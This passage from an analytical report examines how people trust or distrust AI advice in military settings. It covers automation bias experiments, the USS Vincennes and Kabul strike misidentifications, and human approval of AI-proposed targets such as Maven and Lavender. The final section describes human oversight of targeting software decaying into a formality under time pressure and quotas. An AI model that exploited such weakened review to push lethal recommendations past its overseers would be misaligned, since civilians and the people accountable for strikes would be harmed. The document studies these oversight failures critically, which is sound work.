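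Horowitz and Kahn expected the influence of AI advice to depend on how much people knew about AI. They measured "AI background" with an index that combined a knowledge quiz, exposure to the subject and practical experience. In their statistical model, people at the bottom of the index switched after about 20 per cent of AI recommendations. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpreted this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On this account, novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and experts know when to check it.

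The rise and fall is plausible, but the 16 per cent figure should be read with caution. The published coefficients suggest that it is the prediction for a score of 1, which nobody in the sample achieved. At about 0.9, close to the highest score anyone had, the same equation gives roughly 19 per cent, hardly different from the novices' rate. Few participants scored near that. Three quarters scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The unadjusted data also rise and then fall, so the pattern does not come from the equation alone, but the survey contains little information about real experts.

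Switching rates alone also cannot show that experts have better judgement, since experts might switch less either because they recognise bad advice or because they ignore all advice. Horowitz and Kahn offer some evidence for the first explanation. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those with more AI background used the algorithm's advice more accurately, and their accuracy rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. This is closer to evidence of calibrated trust, but it concerns only people with low confidence in their own ability.

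Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round right switched after 18 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. This is reasonable, since a good observer has less to gain from advice.

Describing the algorithm as fully tested made little difference to participants with below-average trust in AI, but it made those with above-average trust substantially more likely to follow the algorithm. It is hard to match an officer's trust to a weapon's reliability if test results do not change how she uses it.

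### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same exercise to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The director of a compulsory international relations course invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

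Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias and aversion in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could work out the answer from the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). The researchers had predicted that cadets would also show less aversion, but the cadets' rate of 44.4 per cent was almost identical to the civilians' 45.1 per cent.

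They also report a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the groups, in which the rates of automation bias are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. These rates are about twice the earlier figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, mainly because the denominator is different. The earlier figures are shares of all trials with AI advice, including trials in which the advice was right and following it could not cause an error. The regression uses only the 870 trials with wrong advice. If about half of the AI's recommendations were wrong, dividing by those trials alone should roughly double the percentages.

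| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct advice, share of trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The regression is more useful to a commander, who needs to know how often an operator will go along with the machine when it makes a mistake. Even those figures probably understate the danger, because some participants had already given the wrong answer before the AI repeated it, so they had no correct answer to abandon.

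#### What the aversion figures count

The aversion rates are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted any participant who did not switch to correct advice as rejecting it. They write that they included only cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials looks too large for that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The analysis contains 516. It therefore probably counted cadets as averse to algorithms when they correctly answered "enemy", received the same answer from the AI and kept it.

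The size of the result also suggests that much of the supposed aversion was agreement with the advice. If about half of the 516 trials came with correct advice, 229 failures to switch would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is unlikely given that they had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice. The figures are weak evidence that cadets and civilians are equally averse, and even weaker evidence that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Kahn and colleagues themselves warn that not switching may reflect confidence in one's first answer.

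#### How far the cadets' result carries

The finding that cadets were less prone to automation bias is more robust, because it held after adjustment for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Adjusting for practice scores was important because cadets were much better at the task than the civilians, who got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, and someone who can see the correct answer is harder to mislead.

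It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. AI background did not significantly predict automation bias in their regression, so the cadets' greater knowledge of AI does not obviously explain the gap. The civilians came from nine countries, and the regression did not adjust for nationality. They also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft requires no technical knowledge and that most people's understanding of AI has changed little. However, people's willingness to believe an AI may have changed between the surveys, even though the task stayed the same.

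Cadets are also a poor substitute for experienced operators. They had not spent months on watch with a weapon, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because the survey moved on when participants received no advice.

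Kahn and colleagues call the cadets better calibrated partly because the cadets paid attention to how well tested an adviser was. Cadets switched after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from advisers with extensive testing, against 4.6 per cent from those still in testing. The civilians made almost no distinction (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Military users should take account of testing, but in this exercise both kinds of adviser gave correct and incorrect recommendations at random, so the description was no guide to actual accuracy. The result shows that cadets respond to evidence about a system's quality, which calibrated trust requires, but it does not show whether their trust would match a real system's performance.

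### A robot that answered at random

Holbrook and colleagues found much greater reliance on a machine in two simulated drone-strike experiments. The first had 135 participants from a university sample, and the second, run online, had 423 from a more varied group.

In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian ally. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify it from memory and rate their confidence. A robot then gave its own identification, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot warned them that it could be wrong, but they did not know that its answers were random. They received no feedback during the task on whether their decisions were correct.

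When the robot contradicted them, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. They changed their decision about whether to kill about as often, in 61.9 and 66.7 per cent of those cases. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answer and became about 16 percentage points more confident in it, although the robot's agreement was no evidence that they were right.

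The advice made participants much less accurate. In the first experiment, their initial identifications were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Participants were less likely to reverse an answer that was correct. They were also less willing to change an identification from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally, which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously.

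A humanlike appearance had little effect on how often people deferred to the machine. In the first experiment, people deferred about equally to a life-sized robot in the room and one on a screen. In the second, they switched to the machine's answer in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with an expressive humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. Software on a military display could therefore have a similar effect without a face or a voice.

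Was it irrational to defer? Participants had seen each picture for less than a second, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 per cent. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Suppose a participant believes she is right 70 per cent of the time and the robot 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree about whether a target is an enemy or an ally, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the robot is

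(0.85 × 0.30) / (0.85 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.15) ≈ 71%.

Given those beliefs, she should change her answer. Her mistake is estimating the robot's accuracy at 85 per cent, because it was right only half the time and she had no good evidence that it was better. The experiments therefore show that people trust a machine without good evidence that it is reliable. They are less useful for showing that people ignore clear evidence against a machine, because the only contrary evidence participants had was a vague memory.

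The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so some of the effect may be ordinary willingness to listen to a partner. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison, but with a moral dilemma instead of target identification. In the study, 62 US military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months, then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again when the same adviser recommended protecting civilians. The results give no sign that cadets deferred to the robot because it was a machine, though the sample is too small to rule out modest differences.

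Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not reproduce military targeting and that researchers should repeat the work with trained personnel. The experiments are evidence of what can happen when an operator is unsure, has no other source to consult and never learns how often the machine is right. They do not show that a robot could reverse two thirds of a drone crew's decisions.

### Officers' attitudes and Israeli strike decisions

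Serving officers appear more reluctant to trust AI than the people in Holbrook's experiments. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems that differ in several features, to estimate how much each feature matters.

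Lushenko also asked service members about fighting alongside AI-enhanced weapons in a hypothetical war with a near-equal power. He varied nine attributes, including how the military used the technology, for what outcome and with what oversight. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that, overall, the respondents questioned the merits of working with such machines. Their trust depended on technical specifications, expected effectiveness and regulation, which is compatible with calibrated trust. A general reluctance is not enough to show aversion. The systems were imaginary, so there was no record of accuracy against which to judge their doubts.

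Attitudes can also be a poor guide to decisions. Lushenko warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers may approve AI-enhanced weapons they do not trust. They might do so because they think the enemy will use such weapons or because their superiors want them. A survey that asks only whether officers trust the weapons would not detect this.

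For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference.

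The study found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, uses it to criticise lawyers and ethicists who assume that people will approve whatever a machine recommends. The challenge is fair because the participants were military personnel, the interface resembled a real one, and the sample was large. However, Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

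The participants may have been right to be more cautious about the machine. Approving fewer machine-recommended strikes is a mistake only if those recommendations are at least as reliable as the human officers' information. If the machine makes more errors, or if its users cannot see how it reached a conclusion that may lead to civilian deaths, extra caution could be good judgement. People can also prefer human sources and still trust both too much. Suppose only half of the proposed strikes from each source are justified, and personnel approve 80 per cent of those from human officers and 70 per cent of those from the machine. They would be more suspicious of the machine but still approve far too many of its proposals.

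### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the designs, because some of the experiments could detect only one kind of error.

| Experiment | What participants had to go on | How researchers judged the decision | Error the design could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | A picture and a list of features to check | Against the correct answer | Automation bias, and aversion only loosely |
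| Holbrook and colleagues | A memory of a picture seen for 0.65 seconds | Against the correct answer, with random advice | Trusting the machine too much |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Information supporting a proposed strike | By comparing approval for machine and human sources | Trusting the machine less than people |

Holbrook and colleagues could hardly have found algorithm aversion, because the advice they tested was random and so never worth following. The Israeli experiments compared two sources, and their main result was which one people preferred, regardless of the quality of either. An armed force cannot learn from either design whether its operators will more often accept the machine's mistakes or reject its correct advice.

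The tasks also differed in how well people could check the advice. The cadets could compare a wing with a guide, and they rarely followed wrong advice. Holbrook's participants had almost nothing to check the advice against, and they changed their minds most of the time. This fits Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people who were good at the task took less advice. An operator with a clear radar picture might therefore reject a wrong label that she would accept if the radar were jammed.

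The consequences of following or rejecting a recommendation also matter. Someone who doubts a proposed strike on a building full of civilians can often refuse it, and refusing feels safer than killing people on a computer's recommendation. But a missile crew that holds fire may be killed. Aversion may therefore be more common in deliberate strikes with high collateral damage, and automation bias more common in fast defensive decisions. The experiments are consistent with this, but none put the same people in both situations, so differences between the participants could also explain the results.

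None of the target-identification experiments also recreated the experience that gave algorithm aversion its name, which is seeing an algorithm make a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn gave feedback only in practice, before any adviser appeared, and Holbrook and colleagues gave none during the task. An operator who had just watched her system mistake an airliner for a missile might respond very differently to its next warning, even if it were correct.

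## Threat perception: mistaking the harmless for the hostile

Operators have expectations about the enemy as well as their machines. Threat perception is the judgement that a person, object or state intends harm and can inflict it. Governments form these judgements about rival states over years, but a missile crew may have only minutes to judge a single aircraft.

A ship's crew can often measure what an aircraft is able to do. It has to infer what the pilot intends from signs such as course, height and radio silence, and harmless aircraft show most of these signs too. An airliner will fly straight towards a ship that lies under its route, and its pilot may miss a warning because he is talking to air traffic control on another frequency. A sign is evidence of an attack only to the extent that attackers show it more often than other aircraft do.

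### The same track on a quiet day and during an alert

How much a sign should worry the crew also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two:

odds of an attack after the sign = odds before the sign × *P*(sign | attacker) / *P*(sign | civilian).

Suppose an attacker is five times as likely as a civilian aircraft to make a fast, direct approach. On a quiet day, when 1 per cent of tracks are attackers, seeing this approach raises the odds of an attacker from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 5 per cent. During an alert, when half of tracks are attackers, it raises the odds from 1:1 to 5:1, a probability of about 83 per cent. The table adds a case in between, and a sign that lowers the odds, such as a steady climb, which a civilian aircraft is five times as likely to make.

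| Probability of an attack beforehand | After a sign five times likelier from an attacker | After a sign five times likelier from a civilian |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 36% | 2% |
| 50% | 83% | 17% |

Two crews can therefore look at the same track, reason correctly, and disagree about whether it is hostile. Expecting an attack is a bias only if the expectation is habitually too high. If an alert leads crews to expect half of all tracks to be attackers when the true figure is one in 20, they will put the probability of an attack at 83 per cent after the fast approach, instead of the correct 21 per cent.

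### Confirmation bias and scenario fulfilment

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence so that it fits what one already believes. An operator who thinks a track is hostile might look for signs of a weapon and never check the airline timetable, or she might take radio silence as defiance when the pilot could just as well be busy.

An operator who misreads an aircraft's movement because she expects an attack counts her expectation twice, since Bayes' rule already includes it in the prior odds. Suppose she starts at 50 per cent, and that a dive is five times likelier from an attacker and a climb five times likelier from a harmless aircraft. If the aircraft climbs, her estimate should fall to 17 per cent. If she mistakes the climb for a dive, it rises to 83 per cent. She will feel that the evidence has confirmed her suspicion, although her suspicion caused her to misread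 it.

Scenario fulfilment is a closely related error in which people fit ambiguous data to an expected course of events. In the familiar sequence of an air attack, the aircraft takes off, turns towards the ship, descends and speeds up. A watcher who thinks she has seen the early stages may perceive the next one even if it does not happen.

Both errors distort what a person believes. A crew may instead fire on weak evidence out of caution, because it thinks missing a real threat would be far worse than a mistaken shot. Armed forces build such caution into their rules. A 1991 US Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote in their comparison of Army and Navy air defence, instructed crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct identification reply. The rule might lead crews to kill too many innocent people, but they can follow it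 without believing that most aircraft that fail to reply correctly are hostile.

After a single shooting, it is hard to tell whether the shooter had a distorted belief about the threat or a low threshold for firing, because "I thought it was an attack" is compatible with both. Experiments can come closer than investigations to separating the two.

### Decisions to shoot in the laboratory

*How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac et al., 2018) describes the "first-person shooter task" that psychologists use to study mistaken threats. A participant looks at a series of street scenes until a person appears holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a wallet. The participant must press "Shoot" for a gun and "Don't Shoot" for anything else.

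The target's race affects the responses of both students and volunteers from the wider community, but the effect varies with time pressure. With a deadline of 0.63 seconds, it shows more reliably in errors: participants shoot unarmed Black targets more often than unarmed White ones. With 0.85 seconds, it tends to show in response times instead. Participants shoot armed Black targets faster than armed White ones, and take longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black targets than unarmed White ones. The extra time seems to let many people correct a first impression, though the impression still slows them down.

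*Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat* describes a similar result from a different task. Payne showed people a Black or a White face and then a picture of a gun or a tool. When they had to answer quickly, they mistook tools for weapons more often after a Black face than after a White one.

Later studies have not always found the same mistakes. *Pulling away from the trigger* reports a large experiment with similar methods in which race made no difference to decisions about unarmed targets. Participants shot armed Black targets more often than armed White ones, so the error lay in not shooting White gunmen. They were asked about their racial attitudes before and after the task, which may have put them on their guard. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* tested about 440 police officers and civilians with Arab and White targets. Participants made fewer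 errors and responded faster when the armed target was Arab than when he was White, but the differences were fairly small, at 0.23 and 0.34 standard deviations. Several samples therefore show an effect of ethnicity on these decisions, but it is less certain that people are more likely to shoot an unarmed member of a minority.

#### Seeing a gun or being ready to shoot

These error rates do not reveal whether participants misjudge what they see or have a lower threshold for shooting some people. The police study used a common measure of the lean towards answering "gun":

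*c* = −0.5 × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

The hit rate is the share of guns that a person calls guns, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that she calls guns. *z* converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone with 90 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms scores zero. Someone with 95 per cent hits and 20 per cent false alarms scores about −0.4, which means she leans towards answering "gun". She could lean that way because she expects more guns or because she is more afraid of missing one.

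Diffusion models use response times to analyse the decision as a build-up of noisy evidence, which ends when the total reaches a boundary for "shoot" or one for "don't shoot". *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan* describes two of the quantities that such a model can estimate separately for Black and White targets. The starting point shows which answer a person leans towards before seeing the object, and the distance between the boundaries shows how much evidence she collects before answering. The model also includes the rate at which evidence from the picture moves her towards one boundary.

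Pleskac and colleagues found that race affected that build-up of evidence. If they are right, people treat the same object as stronger or weaker evidence of a gun depending on the race of the man holding it. Fear of missing a gunman could explain a shifted starting point, but it less easily explains why people would read the same object differently. This is some of the better evidence that a target's identity can distort perception, although it depends on the model fairly describing how people decide.

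Evidence about fear is less direct. The shooter experiment in *Cardiac afferent activity modulates the expression of racial stereotypes* showed pictures at different phases of the heartbeat. The phase changed the effect of race on accuracy (*p* = 0.027), which suggests that signals from the body can influence the decision. But only 30 people took part, and these phases occur in every heartbeat, whether or not a person is afraid, so the result does not show that frightened people make more mistakes.

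These experiments are most relevant to attacks on people whom an operator can see, since a radar track doesn't show a person's face. Participants also face no danger and lose nothing by making a mistake. Investigations of real shootings examine decisions made in real danger, but they have no control group.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, seven minutes after it took off with some 290 people on board. *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

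The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats and turning so sharply that equipment fell over in the control room. Intelligence reports had warned of Iranian action over the 4 July weekend. Iran had also moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft. The airliner had just taken off from there and was flying towards the ship.

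There was also reason to doubt that the aircraft was hostile, since ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been five months earlier. The crew could reasonably put the chance of a hostile aircraft well above 1 per cent, but they still needed to read the later signs correctly.

#### How an airliner became a fighter

The first serious mistake came when a sailor queried the aircraft electronically and saw an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner never sent that code. The sailor had left his equipment set to the area around Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew on, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there. He announced a possible F-14, and others in the control room took up the label.

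The crew's checks did not correct the label. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, another sailor could not find the flight in the published timetable, partly because the room was dark, the timetable involved a change of time zone and the flight was late. An officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand in acknowledgement, but the label stayed.

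The crew's radio warnings were also unlikely to produce evidence against its belief. The crew addressed some of those on the military distress frequency to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", which an airline pilot would have had no reason to answer. It sent others to an unidentified aircraft on the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to be monitoring that frequency. Rogers nevertheless counted the silence among his reasons for firing.

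#### The descent that did not happen

The most puzzling error was about the aircraft's altitude. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the sailor who relayed tactical information began reporting that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The ship's tapes show that it climbed the whole time and was at almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the discrepancy. They suggested scenario fulfilment. The sailor was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and under stress he may have unconsciously distorted the data to match that belief. Fogarty also allowed for simpler explanations. The sailor may have confused altitude with range, which really was falling, or he may have read out ranges that other people took for altitudes. In the second case he need not have misperceived anything, though his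 listeners would still have heard what they expected.

The crew's memories don't help much in choosing between these explanations. Several crew members later recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, but Fogarty found that in one case this was the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed on the report without checking the display in front of him, which showed the altitude rising and could have settled the question. He later testified that the data had meant nothing to him because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable.

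Three other members of the crew supported the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they may not have reached this view independently. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they did not. Suppose each report of a descent is five times as likely if the aircraft is an attacker as it is otherwise. Four independent reports would multiply the odds of an attack by 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 625, and raise an even chance to 99.8 per cent. If three people were merely repeating the first, the odds should rise only fivefold, which raises an even chance to 83 per cent.

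Another American ship, the USS Sides, was following the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, citing its course, its lack of radar emissions, precedent and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. People in his control room were shouting that it was an airliner. This suggests that the evidence could be read as harmless, but the comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and the Sides was not fighting gunboats.

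#### Correct data that nobody used

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's own command and decision system. This is the best support for the view that people can kill by disregarding a machine that is right. "Distrust" is a slightly misleading word here, though, because the air-defence officer never looked at the machine's altitude reading, rather than weighing it against his colleague's and rejecting it.

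The inquiry also does not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that the crew rejected a correct civilian identification. Crowe wrote that the ship's combat system, AEGIS, could not identify types of aircraft and that people had to make that judgement. An operator had entered the first label, "unknown, assumed enemy". The system had the correct altitude and identification code, but its large screens could not show altitude in real time, so the captain and his advisers had to read it off smaller displays.

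It is uncertain whether reporting the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this one report was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. He thought Rogers had to treat the aircraft as hostile while that remained possible.

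Crowe's defence mainly concerns the threshold for firing. Rogers had less than five minutes, and he had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had planned to fire. This may be a good defence of his decision, but the belief that the aircraft was diving was still distorted. The defence also raises a problem for automation, since a fully automatic ship would have held its fire only if its target profile had treated a steady climb as evidence against an attack, and people would have had to write that profile beforehand.

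### The Kabul strike of August 2021

Shortage of time may not fully explain the Vincennes, because American forces made a comparable mistake in Kabul after watching a car for eight hours. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation from the city's airport, a US drone strike killed three men and seven children. Everyone involved in the strike whom investigators interviewed had believed that the car, which posed no threat, was about to be used in an attack.

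An attack at the airport three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence indicated that more attacks were imminent. The strike cell therefore started out thinking an attack somewhere in the city was likely, but it had much less reason to expect one from any particular car.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people for the official review, 22 of them directly involved. The published summary, the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the civilian casualties to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. It found no violation of the laws of war. According to Janes, Said told reporters that he had no reason to question the original intelligence, and that the failure was probably in connecting it to that house and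 that car.

If that connection was wrong from the start, eight hours of surveillance could have made the error worse. Suppose the cell began with a 1 per cent chance that the car was a bomb and then saw ten ordinary movements, such as a stop or the loading of a container. If it judged each movement to be 1.5 times as likely from a bomber as from someone running errands, the odds would rise from 1:99 by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the probability would reach 37 per cent. If the movements were equally likely from either, the probability should have stayed at 1 per cent. Each misjudgement is small, which is why confirmation bias can be hard to notice while it is happening.

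The cell also misjudged who was near the car. CBS News reported that video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but that nobody noticed at the time. Confirmation bias could explain this, since people searching for signs of a bomb may pay less attention to anything else. Ordinary inattention could also explain it, or the video may have been easier to interpret after the event.

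Said himself did not attribute the whole failure to one bias. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he describes an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. The Intercept (2021) was more critical, arguing that the evidence behind such strikes is often "razor thin". That criticism points to a low threshold for striking, where people know their evidence is thin and act anyway, rather than a distorted belief that thin evidence is strong. The summary says that those involved sincerely believed the car was an imminent threat, which suggests distorted belief, but the full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check how confident the strike cell was or which movements it misread.

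### A Ranger officer's mistaken order

Agreement among sources can mislead soldiers on the ground as well. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, about twenty hours into a firefight. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that intercepted radio messages indicated the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

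Ramos does not call this confirmation bias, and his account is too brief to establish it. All the sources agreed, so he may have drawn a sensible conclusion from bad information. But if the snipers and gunners already knew about the intercepts, they may have been primed to see an enemy, and their reports would have added much less evidence beyond the intercepts than they seemed to.

He thinks that AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he argues that machines should not decide whether to kill in close ground combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or aiming a rifle. Soldiers there have to infer intent from context and behaviour, and he thinks software compares patterns without understanding them. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is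 less ambiguity.

His experience supports the first conclusion better than the second. One wrong decision by a trained officer with good information does not alone show that people should keep making such decisions. He must also show that machines would do worse, and for that he relies on a general argument about the limits of AI. The Vincennes case complicates his contrast between land and sky. The Gulf's airspace was structured, with marked air routes and published timetables, yet the crew still had to work out the intent of an aircraft that seemed to fit both military and civilian explanations.

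A system that flags contradictions also helps only if someone attends to it. Ramos had no such system in 2009, but the Vincennes' air-defence officer had the contradictory altitude on the console in front of him.

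## Human approval of targets that software proposes

Armed forces often answer worries about military AI by promising that a person will approve every attack. Keating points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) that people who find this reassuring probably have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not report it to his superiors.

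Petrov's check was valuable because he could say no. Approval is only a formality when the person giving it would approve almost any target, whether because she trusts the software, has no time to check the target, or knows that her commander wants the strike. The cases below involve decision-support systems, except for some Ukrainian drones that are partly autonomous.

### How approval becomes a formality

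Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to the first value a person sees. Suppose software marks a vehicle as a missile launcher with 92 per cent confidence, and a reviewer then studies the image. Without the label, she would have put the chance at 50 per cent. Having seen it, she starts from 92, notices a few details that don't fit, and lowers her estimate to 80. Some of the difference between 50 and 80 may be justified, since an accurate system's label is evidence, but the rest is due to anchoring.

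In the experiments on aircraft recognition and simulated drone strikes, participants gave their own answers before they saw any advice, so the experiments could not measure the effect of seeing a proposal first. A person who reviews a list of proposed targets sees the proposal first and may never form an independent opinion. The experiments may therefore understate how strongly a proposal influences a reviewer.

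Time pressure makes this worse because a hurried reviewer skips the slowest checks, such as phoning a colleague or asking for new imagery, and is left rereading the file that produced the proposal. A long list has the same effect even without a deadline, since every extra hour on one target leaves less time for the others. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Steven Feldstein, a former US official, tells O'Connor (2026) that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets.

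Commanders may also want more targets. Feldstein thinks that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the pace of strikes with success. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, adds that some military interfaces set high quotas for hits and reward successful units with more weapons. She is campaigning for binding rules and doesn't name the systems, but the incentive is easy to understand, because a reviewer who rejects a third of the proposed targets makes her unit look unproductive.

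This pressure can grow as a war goes on. According to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, the head of US Central Command told the White House in July 2026 that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets in Iran. If a command in that position still judges itself by the number of strikes, its staff can keep the number up only by proposing weaker targets. No public evidence shows that this happened in Iran.

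Weak evidence is also harder to recognise in a well-written document. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers hid their uncertainty long before AI, but AI makes it much easier to be confident without seeing where the data came from. Maven, the main American targeting system, also drafts legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A commander who wants to refuse such a target has to find a flaw in a case for the strike that already looks complete.

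### Review time per target

The time available for each review follows from a simple sum:

minutes per review = (reviewers × hours each works × 60) / (targets × reviews per target).

Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff. The table applies both staff sizes to 1,000 targets. The hours and the number of reviews are assumptions. The table also counts everyone as a reviewer, which overstates the larger cell's capacity for review.

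| Reviewers | Hours each works | Reviews per target | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 1 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 36 | 1 | 43.2 |
| 20 | 36 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 2,000 | 12 | 1 | 1,440 |

Software that replaces 99 per cent of the staff also removes 99 per cent of the human time available for checking, unless the commander keeps some of those people on as reviewers.

Fourteen minutes may be more than enough time to review a missile launcher on an open road. If the 20 reviewers in the first row spent two minutes on each of 900 obvious targets, they would have more than two hours for each of the other 100. But this works only if someone knows which targets are doubtful, because a target that everyone wrongly believes to be certain would get only two minutes.

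### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army used two decision-support systems, Lavender and Gospel, to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, which proposed suspected Hamas members as targets. Intelligence officers described spending about 20 seconds on each target, although, according to Keating's account of the report, there was evidence that the system was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

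A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target reviews 180 an hour. If a tenth of them are wrong and she approves them all, she approves 18 wrongly marked people an hour.

This account comes from what officers told journalists, not from logs of review times. The army denied it and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. But the army was describing its own procedures, which is weak evidence of what tired people did during a bombing campaign.

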